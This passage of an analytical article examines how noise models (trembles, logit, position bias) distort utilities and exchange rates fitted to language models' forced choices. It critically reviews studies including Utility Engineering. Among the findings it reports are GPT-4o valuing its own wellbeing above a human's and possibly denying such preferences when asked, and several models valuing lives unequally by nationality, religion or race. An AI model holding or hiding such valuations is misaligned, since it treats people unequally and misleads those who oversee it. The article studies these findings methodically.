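| Most cautious 20%, random parameter | 1.92 | 1.87 |

In both groups, estimating λ removed about two thirds of the disagreement between the models. It barely changed the random parameter estimates.

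To see whether the remaining difference was a bias, Conte and Hey generated 1,000 artificial data sets from each model, using Apesteguia and Ballester's estimates as the true values. When they fitted the model that had generated the data, the average estimate of ρ was almost exactly right. When they fitted the other model, the average estimate was 0.696 for a true value of 0.661, and 0.676 for a true value of 0.752. The correct model also fitted better, so an analyst with this much data could tell which one to use.

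Conte and Hey conclude that the standard model is safe, but their simulation supports a narrower claim because each data set came from a single set of parameters. Real people differ in risk aversion and precision, and an analyst who pools their data may have to assume how the two traits are related.

Wilcox estimated ρ and λ separately for 53 people who had each made 500 choices, and found that the logarithm of λ rose almost linearly with ρ. The slope was 4.24, just above the 4.09 needed to put people in the right order on the experiment's own questions. But if the same relation held for new questions with prizes of £100, £150 and £200, the reversals would return. Wilcox shows that any fixed slope fails once the lowest prize is high enough.

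Conte and Hey (2026) return to the problem of scale in *REDRUM*. Under CRRA, multiplying all payoffs by k multiplies every utility gap by k^(1−ρ). If every question is rescaled by the same k, the analyst can divide λ by k^(1−ρ) and get exactly the same fit for each ρ.

Problems arise when an experiment mixes questions with different stakes. Suppose a person with ρ = 0.5 makes errors equally often at ordinary stakes and at stakes 100 times higher. A standard model with a single λ predicts far fewer errors at the higher stakes unless ρ is close to 1, where changing the stakes barely changes the utility gaps between options. Fitting the model therefore pulls the estimate of ρ towards 1, even though the person's actual ρ is 0.5. Conte and Hey show in simulations that letting the noise differ between groups of questions, with few extra parameters, makes the estimates stable again. An experimenter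 can plan for this by including enough questions at each level of stakes to estimate its noise.

### Questions that let errors cancel

Experimenters can reduce bias by changing the questions, without a detailed model of noise. Random errors on Andersson and colleagues' ten-row price list pull the number of safe choices towards five, so it helps to put the row where people are likely to switch in the middle of the list. Andersson and colleagues discussed such balanced lists in a 2020 paper on robust inference about risk attitudes.

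If people differ, no single list is balanced for everyone, but using two lists where errors bias the count in opposite directions can help. The person with ρ = 0.3 in the earlier example should make three safe choices on one list and seven on the other. If they choose at random on a share e of rows, errors add 2e to the first count and subtract 2e from the second, so the total is correct. For someone who should make five and eight safe choices, the total is too low by 3e.

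Balancing can also keep errors from shifting a group's average, but it doesn't stop them from shrinking the differences between people. Someone who would make s safe choices without error makes (1 − e) × s + 5e on average, where e is the share of rows on which they choose at random. If everyone chooses at random on 40% of rows, a real difference of two safe choices looks like a difference of 1.2.

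Analysts can correct for this by repeating questions. A person who chooses at random on a share e of rows changes their answer to a repeated question with probability e × (1 − e/2). For the careless person in the earlier example, this probability is 32%, so the analyst can work out that e = 0.4. That person made 3.8 safe choices on average on the first list. Solving 3.8 = 0.6s + 2 gives the correct number of safe choices, s = 3.

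This correction assumes a constant error rate, which the experiments with dominated gambles contradict. If people err mainly on rows close to their switching point, the errors roughly cancel on their own, so the correction pushes the estimate too far from the middle of the list.

In another design, economists ask the same people to choose between options and to value each one. If preferences are stable and noise is symmetric, someone who chooses the safer option more than half the time should also give it the higher value more than half the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that this only weakly restricts the percentages of a group's choices and valuations that favour the safer option, because people differ in both preferences and noise. Even under their strictest assumptions, half of all possible combinations of the two percentages are consistent with stable preferences. Of 424 experiments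 with this design, only 12% had results that differed significantly from what stable preferences allow.

Comparing each person's choices with their own stated valuations gives a sharper test. Suppose people's true values for a gamble are normally distributed with a mean of $10 and a variance of 4, and their stated values include independent normal noise that also has a variance of 4. If someone states a value of $14, the best estimate of their true value is $12, because half of the variation in stated values is noise. This person will probably choose $13 for sure over the gamble. An analyst who treated $14 as the true value would call that choice inconsistent.

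O'Donoghue and colleagues built this reasoning into the test that rejected stable preferences in about 80% of their 84 groups of questions. The direction of the inconsistency depended on the type of question:

- When people compared a sure sum with a gamble that had two outcomes, choices tended to imply more risk aversion than valuations.
- When the gamble had three outcomes, valuations tended to imply more.
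- When both options were gambles with two outcomes, there was no systematic difference.

An analyst who corrected all choices for excess caution would therefore make some estimates worse. The data also suggest that choices and valuations aren't equally noisy, so anyone who combines them needs to estimate the noise in each separately.

### Response times

The corrections so far assume something about the distribution of errors, even if only that it is symmetric. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed that response times can sometimes replace this assumption. Their method mainly requires that people answer faster when the options seem further apart in value at that moment, though the analyst doesn't need to know how much faster.

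The argument works as follows:

1. Choose any time limit t. Answers given before t come from occasions when the perceived gap was larger than some size z.
2. The share of all occasions on which the person picks A before t is therefore the probability that A seems better by more than z. The share on which they pick B before t is the probability that B seems better by more than z.
3. The average perceived gap equals the first probability minus the second, added up over all values of z.
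4. If early choices of A are at least as common as early choices of B for every time limit, every term in that sum is zero or positive. On average, A must be at least as good as B.

The condition compares shares of all occasions, so it can fail even when A answers are faster on average, because there may be very few of them.

The earlier agent perceives A as better by 1 unit on 70% of occasions and B as better by 3 units on the other 30%. If it takes two seconds to respond to the smaller gap and one second to respond to the larger one, then after one second it has picked B on 30% of occasions and A on none. After two seconds, A leads by 70% to 30%. Neither option leads throughout, so the analyst draws no conclusion. An analyst who looked only at the majority would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers A. If all the answers had taken the same time, A would have led throughout, and the majority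 would have reliably shown the agent's preference.

In the example, the agent prefers B on average, but the test can't detect this. The argument fails if something besides the perceived gap affects response speed differently for the two answers, for example, if people press the left-hand button faster.

Response times are harder to use with language models. A model that answers with a single letter does about the same amount of computation whichever letter it picks, so the time taken reveals little. A researcher could count the tokens a model writes before it answers, but would first have to show that models reason longer when the options are closer in value.

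### Predicting answers to new questions

Choosing between these corrections by goodness of fit can favour a model that is flexible enough to describe the existing data but predicts new choices badly. Wilcox therefore estimated several models from the answers to one set of Hey and Orme's questions and used them to predict the answers to another.

Wilcox fitted the models to questions in which the three prizes were £0, £10 and £20 or £0, £10 and £30, then predicted choices when the prizes were £10, £20 and £30. This was a hard test because people chose the safer gamble 76% of the time in the first set of questions and only 38% of the time in the second. The probabilities of the low, middle and high prizes were the same in both sets, so they can't explain the change.

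The table shows log likelihoods, which are sums of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to the actual choices. Numbers closer to zero are better. The fit columns use all three sets of prizes. Rank-dependent utility allows people to distort probabilities.

| Noise model | Expected utility, fit | Expected utility, prediction | Rank-dependent utility, fit | Rank-dependent utility, prediction |
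|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −5,311 | −2,409 | −5,208 | −2,395 |
| Random preferences | −5,348 | −2,357 | −5,218 | −2,336 |
| Contextual utility | −5,297 | −2,303 | −5,190 | −2,281 |

Changing the theory of preference improves fit more than changing the noise model does, but changing the noise model can improve prediction more. Replacing expected utility with rank-dependent utility improves fit by more than 100 points under each noise model, while changing the noise model improves it by at most 51. For prediction, changing the theory gains at most 21 points, while changing the noise model gains up to 113.

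Contextual utility predicted significantly better than each of the others, although its advantage over logit in fit was not significant. But the practical difference is modest. A gain of 113 points over 4,000 predicted choices raised the typical probability given to the actual choice from 55.0% to 56.5%.

Wilcox's simulations had shown that models fitted to each person separately predict poorly with this many answers, so he estimated how preferences and noise were distributed across the whole group. He also found that the problem is especially severe for the practical versions of random preferences. A poor result for that model may therefore reflect a lack of data.

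Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making Under Risk*, tested predictions about new people instead of new questions. They used 20 choices from each of 84 Greek students, ten from a standard ten-row list and ten from the same list with payoffs five times as large. They left out one student at a time, fitted each model to the rest, and calculated the log likelihood of the omitted student's choices.

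| Noise model | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | −759.0 | −759.4 | −724.7 |
| Probit with contextual utility | −733.9 | −714.0 | −705.6 |
| Logit | −747.6 | −747.7 | −730.4 |
| Logit with contextual utility | −729.0 | −715.8 | −710.1 |

Contextual utility improved the predictions in all six comparisons. It also changed a conclusion about the students' preferences. Without it, rank-dependent utility predicted no better than expected utility, so there was no sign that the students distorted probabilities, but rank-dependent utility predicted clearly better once contextual utility was included.

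The estimated preferences changed too. Under rank-dependent utility with probit noise, ρ was 0.65 and probabilities were only slightly distorted. Adding contextual utility reduced ρ to about zero and made the distortion so strong that the students would practically ignore any chance below 20%. The same cautious choices now appeared to come from how the students treated probabilities instead of how they valued money.

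Some of the other differences that Drichoutis and Lusk report are smaller than they look. In the mixture without contextual utility, the estimated share of choices that follow expected utility was 14% with probit noise and 85% with logit noise. But under both noise models, the estimates include a large group with a ρ of about 0.7 and a small one with a ρ of about −0.6. The main difference is which group is labeled expected utility.

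The evidence for contextual utility is also narrower than six wins out of six suggests. All the questions within a list used the same four prizes, so the range of prizes changed only when the payoffs were multiplied by five. The test therefore mostly shows that higher stakes reduced errors less than ordinary probit and logit predict. Wilcox's test, which used several sets of prizes, supports the model as a whole more strongly.

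### What the noise model implies about people's welfare

Economists also use these models to estimate how much people lose by making mistakes. The expected loss on one question is the utility gap multiplied by the chance of choosing the worse option. With logit noise, a gap of 1 and λ = 1, that is 1 × 27% = 0.27. If the gap grows to 1.5, the loss is still 0.27, because the person makes fewer mistakes but loses more utility with each one. If the gap stays at 1 and λ rises to 3, the loss falls to 0.05.

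*Stochastic models in experimental economics* (Monroe, 2018) studied the welfare people lose through their errors, using populations whose members follow expected utility or rank-dependent utility. The parts of the model unrelated to preferences tended to affect the welfare estimates more than the preference parameters did. An analyst can therefore estimate what people want fairly well and still misjudge how much welfare they lose through errors.

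The choice of noise model also determines whether the analyst can identify errors. Monroe argues that analysts can coherently identify mistakes under models with random errors or trembles, but not under random preference models. If every choice follows the preference a person has at that moment, the analyst has no stable standard for calling any choice wrong. This is a serious drawback for a model that describes human choices comparatively well.

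Even choosing the theory of preference separately for each person can make welfare estimates less accurate. Monroe found that tests often assign people the wrong theory, and that the resulting errors in estimated welfare can be large. In a hypothetical population where some people followed rank-dependent utility and others did not, assuming that everyone followed it gave more accurate welfare estimates on average than first testing who followed which theory.

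## Utilities fitted to language models' forced choices

Economists tested their noise models with dominated gambles, repeated questions and predictions about new choices. The best-known utilities for language models come from a simpler procedure. Mazeika and colleagues fitted Thurstone's model, with a separate variance for each outcome, to the answers of 18 open and 5 proprietary language models. Their version has no tremble and no term for position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of its place or label.

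### From answers to exchange rates

The procedure has five steps:

1. In most experiments, the researchers ask each A-or-B question ten times at a sampling temperature of 1, and they also swap the two outcomes and ask again.
2. They pool the answers from both orders. If the model picks the first outcome in 14 of 20 answers, its share is 70%.
3. They find the mean utility and the variance for each outcome that best account for all the shares.
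4. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The program starts with random pairs, then mostly adds pairs whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes it has rarely compared, and refits.
5. They check the fit on other pairs. A prediction counts as correct if it names the outcome that the model picked more often.

Exchange rates need a second stage. The researchers write outcomes of the form "N units of good X", fit their utilities as above, and then draw a curve through the fitted means:

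U_X(N) = a_X × ln N + b_X

They drop a good if its mean squared error around the curve exceeds 0.05. To find how much of good Y is worth one unit of good X, they set the two curves equal. If both goods have the same slope a, the answer is

exchange rate = exp([b_X − b_Y] / a)

A constant λ cancels out of this ratio even if its value is wrong. But anything that changes the slope and the offset between the goods by different factors changes the exponent, and a modest change in the exponent can change the rate greatly.

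### What the fits found

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models gave more coherent answers. One measure was how often three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If coin flips decided all three preferences, a quarter of trios would be cycles, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. The fitted utilities were also more accurate for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

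These results are good evidence that the larger models have a fairly stable order of preference for this kind of question, but they are little help in determining which noise model is right. Logit, probit, Thurstone's model and a fixed ranking with trembles all imply that majority choices form no cycles. Accuracy depends only on which of two fitted means is higher, so two noise models that produce the same ranking have the same accuracy, even if the gaps between their means are very different.

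Accuracy is also a coarse test of exchange rates. Suppose a researcher offers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of each of two goods, X and Y, which makes 28 pairs of options, and the agent values one unit of X as much as 4.5 units of Y. Fitted rates of 1.1 and 9 both predict the preferred option in all 28 pairs. A rate of 11.5 fails only on the three pairs that offer ten times as much of Y as of X, so it is still 89% accurate.

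Gambles provide a better test of the size of the gaps between utilities. The average difference between a gamble's fitted utility and the expected utility of its outcomes shrank as models became more capable, and so did the difference for uncertain events whose probabilities were not in the prompt. This is the strongest evidence in *Utility Engineering* that the fitted utilities capture more than a ranking. But small errors can matter for exchange rates. With a slope of 0.5, an error of 0.2 in the offset between two goods changes the rate by a factor of exp(0.4), or about 1.5.

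### Exchange rates for lives

The exchange rates drew the most attention. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

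Superficial changes to the prompt produced mean utilities that correlated highly with the originals, both for GPT-4o and for its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. The changes were translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the question, replacing the labels "A" and "B", and putting the questions after long records of software work. Mean utilities at different sampling temperatures had correlations above 0.99. The number of answers per question made more difference, at least for GPT-4o.

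A high correlation between two sets of utilities is much better evidence that they rank very different outcomes in the same order than that they imply similar exchange rates. Suppose two wordings of a question each produce utilities for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of two goods, X and Y. Utility rises with ln N under both wordings, but at any given quantity X's utility is higher than Y's by 1.5 under the first and by 0.75 under the second. One unit of X is then worth 4.5 units of Y under the first wording and 2.1 under the second, but the correlation between the two sets of utilities is 0.99. Even if the second wording removed X's lead entirely, so that the exchange rate fell to 1, the correlation would still be 0.96. It stays high because most of the variation comes from the difference between 1 unit and 1,000, which the wording doesn't affect. A list of outcomes that includes both receiving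 a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth has a lot of this kind of variation.

The temperature check is even weaker evidence about noise. If sampling were the only source of noise, changing the temperature would only rescale the utilities, so the correlation would be 1 whether or not the exchange rates were right.

### How a tremble inflates an exchange rate

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how far an unmodelled tremble can shift an exchange rate. It does not re-estimate any model's values.

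Suppose the utility of N units is ln N for good Y and ln N + 1.5 for good X, so one unit of X is worth exp(1.5), or about 4.5, units of Y. The agent chooses by the logit rule with λ = 1, except that it picks at random some share of the time. An analyst who doesn't know about the random picks fits a logit model, using a comparison of 100 units with 1 unit of the same good to determine the slope and a comparison of one unit of X with one of Y to determine the offset.

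| Tremble | Share choosing 100 units over 1 | Share choosing X over Y | Inferred exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.818 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 0.966 | 0.802 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 0.941 | 0.786 | 8.7 |
| 20% | 0.892 | 0.754 | 11.5 |

With a 20% tremble, the analyst's calculation goes as follows:

1. A share of 0.892 implies a gap of ln(0.892/0.108) = 2.11 between 100 units and 1 unit. The true gap is ln 100 = 4.61.
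2. Dividing 2.11 by 4.61 gives a slope of 0.46 instead of 1.
3. A share of 0.754 implies an offset of 1.12 instead of 1.5.
4. The inferred rate is exp(1.12/0.46), which is 11.5 before rounding.

The tremble reduces the large gap by more than half but the small one by only a quarter. The analyst concludes that extra units matter little to the agent, and therefore that it would take many units of Y to make up for one of X.

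Replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's normal curve, with equal variances, slightly increases the error. The inferred rate is 12.9 with the 20% tremble. Even without a tremble it is 6.0, because the normal curve is wrong for this agent. A fit with separate variances and hundreds of comparisons could behave differently, since the variances might account for part of the tremble.

The tremble exaggerates an existing preference, which matters when the finding that alarms people is the size of the ratio. It cannot reverse which good is worth more, and it cannot create a preference. If the agent values the two goods equally, it splits its choices evenly with or without a tremble, and the inferred rate is 1.

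The error also depends on which questions the analyst asks. If the slope comes from a comparison of 10 units with 1, the inferred rate is 5.2 instead of 11.5. Very small utility gaps all shrink by the same 20%, so the errors in slope and offset cancel. The program that Mazeika and colleagues used tends to select pairs with similar utilities, which should reduce the error, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing the tremble.

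A researcher can avoid the problem by finding the amounts at which choices split evenly. In the example, these are 4.5 units of Y for one of X, whatever the size of the tremble. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar to measure patience. They had models choose between $1,000 now and various larger or smaller sums up to five years later, then fitted a logistic curve to find the later sum that a model would choose half the time. Those estimates require only that the noise be symmetric and that the offers extend to both sides of the even split. The exchange rates for lives depend on more assumptions.

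### Does following position mean indifference?

Position bias is an obvious source of trembles in language models. If a model picks whichever option comes first 20% of the time, regardless of content, then pooling both orders gives each option half of those answers. The pooled shares are therefore the same as those of an agent with a 20% tremble.

Mazeika and colleagues found order effects even in the strongest models they tested. When neither option was clearly preferred, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in both orders of the options, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt allows no neutral answer. A person who doesn't care which of two options they get might similarly tick the first box.

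Their case rests on two pieces of evidence. First, when offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 it picked the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it picked the car in both orders, so the position effect appeared only when the two options were plausibly worth about the same. Second, across many models, utilities fitted to answers pooled over both orders predicted other choices much better than utilities fitted without pooling. If models had no real preferences, there would be no reason to expect averaging out the position effect to reveal such a regular order.

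Critics in the online discussion of the paper doubted that the answers measure preferences in the intended sense, and some thought an option's position often influenced the answer more than its content did. One suggested giving position its own utility and estimating how much a favourable position is worth, in dollars or lives, along with the other utilities. The critic later conceded that the argument about indifference made sense, but the suggestion deserves more attention than it got, because both pieces of evidence are also consistent with it.

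Suppose the log odds of choosing an option are the utility gap plus a fixed bonus for the favoured slot. Position then decides the answer whenever the gap is smaller than the bonus, and content decides it otherwise. GPT-4o's answers about the car would look the same under this assumption, but they would show only that the car is worth between $1,000 and $10,000 to the model, not that it is worth $3,000. Pooling the orders would also improve the predictions, because it removes most of the bonus. Mazeika and colleagues compared pooling with ignoring the effect of position, but not with a fit that has a term for position.

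The two readings lead to different utilities. The table assumes a position bonus of 3.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| True utility gap | 1 | 4 |
| Share choosing the better option in the favoured slot | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Share choosing it in the other slot | 11.9% | 73.1% |
| Pooled share | 55.1% | 86.5% |
| Gap that a logit fit infers from the pooled share | 0.20 | 1.86 |

The true gaps differ by a factor of 4, but the inferred gaps differ by a factor of 9. An analyst who assumes a position bonus can recover the true gaps by averaging the log odds, instead of the shares, from the two orders. For the small gap, the log odds are 4 and −2, which average to 1.

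In both cases, the better option's pooled share stays above 50% whatever the size of the bonus. The dispute therefore matters mainly for the strength of a model's preferences rather than their order. A researcher would need the model's internal scores or many more answers per question to find out whether the effect of position stays constant as the gap grows.

### What the questions ask

Some of the criticism concerned the prompt's wording rather than the noise. The prompt asks which of two observations implies the better state of the world, so a model might treat the options as news. News that someone in a rich country survived a disease that is rare there may be worse than the same news from a country where the disease is common, because it suggests an outbreak. A model could judge this way and still value the two lives equally. The research team replied that the actual prompts mention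 only terminal illness, which occurs everywhere.

One critic reran the released code with each option reworded to say that one group is saved and the other dies. The table shows the reported exchange rates for GPT-4o.

| | Original wording | Both consequences stated |
|---|---|---|
| US lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The groups kept the same order under both wordings, but most of the difference between the groups disappeared under the new one. The research team accepted that the numbers could change, since the new wording describes different states of the world, and said that letting models reason before they answered also brought the rates much closer to 1. An exchange rate from one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate under another, and no noise model can correct for this. These results don't establish which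 wording captures what GPT-4o values. The same critic noticed that the fit sometimes ranked receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000. This is presumably estimation error, because the models chose sensibly when asked about such pairs directly.

### The same method on newer models

In late 2025 an independent writer published updated exchange rates for models released that year, using a similar method. By this account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white person's life at an eighth of a black person's and an eighteenth of a South Asian person's. GPT-5 valued most racial groups about equally but white people at about a twentieth of the others. xAI's Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that came close to valuing everyone equally.

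Among the categories for immigrants, Claude Haiku 4.5 put "undocumented immigrants" at the top of the list and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. The two terms describe the same people, so its answers evidently depended on the words' connotations. The update reported that this model valued an undocumented immigrant's life at about 7,000 times that of an immigration enforcement officer. Since 7,000 is exp(8.85), reducing the exponent by a quarter would lower the ratio to about 770. The fit is therefore good evidence of which of these descriptions the model favours, but very weak evidence of the size of the ratio.

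Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used the same kind of fit to study GPT-5.1's views on teaching. A panel of experts had helped to draw up 48 educational principles. Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each principle, one following it, one neutral and one contradicting it, and asked GPT-5.1 to choose between the scenarios in each of the 10,296 possible pairs ten times. The preferences were 99.78% transitive, and the fitted utilities matched the model's majority answer in 92.79% of pairs.

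The design makes these impressive figures easier to get. In two thirds of the pairs, the two scenarios differ in whether they follow, ignore or contradict their principle. A model that only preferred good teaching to neutral, and neutral to bad, would answer all of those pairs consistently. Autenrieth also adopts the view that position effects signal indifference and averages over the two presentation orders. The study therefore adds no independent support for the noise model, though it does extend the evidence for a stable preference order to a newer model and a new subject.

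### Do fitted utilities affect how well a model works?

Even a perfect fit to questionnaire answers might not predict what a model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026). They first fitted utilities for seven models in each of four domains: the religion of people saved, the nationality of people saved, the species of animals saved, and political policies. All 28 fits passed the paper's threshold of 0.85 accuracy on held-out pairs, with scores from 0.889 to 1.000 and a mean of 0.944.

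Much of that accuracy probably comes from the numbers in the outcomes. In the religion domain, where the fits were most accurate, the three highest-ranked outcomes for every model involved saving 1,000 people and the three lowest involved saving one. A ranking based only on the number of people would therefore get many pairs right, but would show nothing about how a model compares religions. The fits were least accurate for policies, which have no such numbers.

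Zhou and Ackerman also asked the questions at temperature 0, so the pooled share for a pair is almost always 0%, 50% or 100% and provides little information about the size of the gap in utility.

They then gave the models four writing tasks (essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese). The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. In each matched pair of prompts, one promised an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other promised an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the promises. The table shows how often they preferred the text written for the top-third outcome, excluding ties.

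| Comparison | Share preferring the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort or none | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

Direct instructions to try hard improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the judges could detect better writing. Promising harmful outcomes made the writing worse, so the outcomes could also affect it. But the models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly than for outcomes they ranked low, and no combination showed a reliable effect. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays.

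A wrong noise model is unlikely to explain this result, because the main comparison requires only that the fitted utilities rank the options in roughly the right order. The analysis of larger and smaller gaps is more sensitive to the noise model, because it uses the fitted sizes of those gaps.

Other explanations are possible. The models may not treat a sponsor's promise in a prompt as real, and the interval is still consistent with a small effect. The judges also declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons of high-utility and low-utility outcomes, so they could have missed subtle differences in quality. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. This conclusion is well supported for writing quality, but the evidence is more mixed for other kinds of behaviour. They cite a study by Slama and colleagues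 from earlier in 2026 in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and some of their refusals.

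## Internal scores and tests of whether inconsistency is noise

Mazeika and colleagues needed a noise model to turn shares of choices into utility gaps. A researcher who can read a language model's logits doesn't have to assume a noise model for the sampling step, because sampling follows the logit choice model exactly. But the logits change when someone swaps the order of the options or rewords the question.

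Suppose a model's logit gap in favour of option X averages 0.4. Putting X first adds 1.2 and putting it second subtracts 1.2, while one wording adds 0.4 and another subtracts 0.4. The four prompts then have gaps of 2.0, −0.4, 1.2 and −1.2. At τ = 1 the model picks X in 88%, 40%, 77% and 23% of answers, or 57% overall. An analyst who sees only the overall share and assumes logit noise infers a gap of 0.28 instead of 0.4. Although the logit formula is exact for each prompt, it fails for the four together because averaging shifted logistic curves produces a curve that is flatter in the middle.

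### Reading risk attitudes from logits

Buchanan and Foster read the logits of seven open models and estimated the same quantities for five proprietary models, mostly from repeated answers. All 12 models answer without reasoning first, and each had to reply with a single letter. The questions offered two investment portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Every question also appeared with the portfolios swapped.

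The analysis assumes that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percentage points, has the utility

u = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where β measures risk aversion. Utility gaps change in a straight line with β, so the formula avoids risk-aversion reversals. For the open models, the estimation has three steps:

1. Subtract the logit of "B" from the logit of "A", once in the original order and once with the portfolios swapped.
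2. Take half the difference between the two results. A liking for one letter or slot adds the same amount to both, so it cancels.
3. Regress these corrected gaps on the differences in μ and in σ² + μ². The coefficient on μ is λ at τ = 1, in logit units per percentage point of return. Dividing the other coefficient by −λ gives β.

The estimates of λ ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B, a factor of 38. All 12 models were risk averse, and β, which measures risk aversion, varied much less, from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Starting from a portfolio with a 10% return and a 20% standard deviation, the least risk-averse model would need 1.6 extra percentage points of return before choosing a portfolio with a 30% standard deviation, and the most risk-averse would need 8.4.

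One sample question offers a choice between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and another with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation. The estimates imply that both Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B prefer the second portfolio, but Gemma 4 picks it 99.95% of the time and Llama 53%. Gemma 4 may care more about the difference, or it may produce more extreme logits. The logits can't distinguish these explanations because they contain only the product of λ and utility. Comparing β between models is safer because λ cancels.

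β also depends on the wording, and for some models a change of wording matters as much as a change of model. Ministral 3 8B was the most risk averse of the 12 models under the main wording, with a β of 0.0114, but under two alternative wordings its β was 0.0043, close to Gemma 4's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three wordings gave 0.0091, 0.0058 and 0.0002. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

The prompt fully determines an open model's logits, so any variation the regression leaves unexplained must come from an error in the assumed formula. The regression explained 89% to 98% of the variation on the main questions, which Buchanan and Foster had selected for large differences in return and risk, but only 48% to 71% on questions drawn at random. Part of that drop occurs because the same misfit is a larger share of the variation when the gaps are smaller. But λ was also 7% to 47% higher on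 the random questions, which suggests that logit gaps grow less than proportionally with the assumed utility gaps. If so, λ is not constant, although β changed by at most 12%.

As a check, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045. On new questions they recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both values are close to their targets, but the differences are larger than the reported standard errors can explain. The training pushed the logit gaps towards λ times the assumed utility gap, so the check confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold but does not show that ordinary models satisfy them.

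### Dominated, identical and irrelevant options

When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all 12 models favoured it every time after results from the two presentation orders were combined. This test is lenient because the better portfolio only has to be more likely to be chosen than the other. Preferences were transitive in 86% to 100% of the portfolio trios that could reveal a cycle.

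The models did much worse when both letters described the same portfolio. An agent that cares only about content would split its choices evenly, but nine of the 12 models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average.

They also failed a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed the odds between those two in every model. The softmax guarantees independence within one prompt, because the odds of A against B depend only on their two logits, but a question with a third portfolio is a new prompt and produces new logits.

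Buchanan and Foster score this failure as 2/(1 + exp(s)), where s is the size of the shift in log odds, so a score of 1 means no shift. Gemma 4 had the worst score, 0.12, and Llama 3.1 8B had the best, 0.92. These average scores correspond to shifts of roughly 2.7 and 0.16. Dividing by each model's λ gives shifts worth 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama, so the extra portfolio arguably disturbed Llama's valuations more. A high λ lowers a model's score. When they fine-tuned otherwise identical models to target λs of 1, 2 and 4, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and then 0.50.

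### Is the position effect constant?

Position effects may reflect indifference, as Mazeika and colleagues think, or a fixed bonus for whichever option is in one slot. Logits can be used to compare the two explanations.

In their main text, Buchanan and Foster state that models follow position only when the portfolios are exactly the same, which would make the effect harmless. Their own appendix contradicts this. For the seven open models, it reports how often the model picked the same slot in both orders:

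- never in 1,260 pairs of questions where one portfolio dominated the other;
- in 14% of pairs where one portfolio offered more return for more risk;
- in 42% of pairs designed to give the two portfolios equal utility.

This concentration on close choices doesn't show that the bias is stronger there. The corrected logit gaps averaged 6.1, 4.2 and 1.8 in the three groups, so a bias of constant size would also decide more answers in the last group than in the first.

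The size of the effect in logits is a better guide. The first column of the table gives the approximate size, but not the direction, of each model's logit gap between the letters, converted from its average score on identical portfolios. In the other columns, a positive number means the first slot is favoured.

| Model | Identical portfolios | Main questions, average effect | Random questions, average effect |
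|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | more than 10 | −0.57 | −0.72 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 7.7 | 1.38 | 1.60 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 0.30 | −0.99 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.1 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

With a constant bonus, each model's effect would be about the same size in all three columns. In five of the seven models, the effect is at least three times as large on identical portfolios as on the others. For Qwen 3 8B, the direction of the effect also depends on which questions the researcher asks.

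This partly supports the indifference reading, since position affects choices most when the options are otherwise identical. But position also decided 14% of ordinary trade-offs, and a model might be responding to the oddity of a question with two identical options.

The correction for open models works even if the effect of position varies from pair to pair. If position adds some amount b to a pair's gap in both orders, taking half the difference between the two gaps removes b. The estimates for proprietary models use a single position term for all questions, so if the true effect varies, they treat the variation as noise in the choices.

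Buchanan and Foster also let four of the open models reason before answering. The position effect grew in all four; in Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. Estimated risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. Measurements from single-letter answers are therefore a poor substitute for measurements on a model that reasons first.

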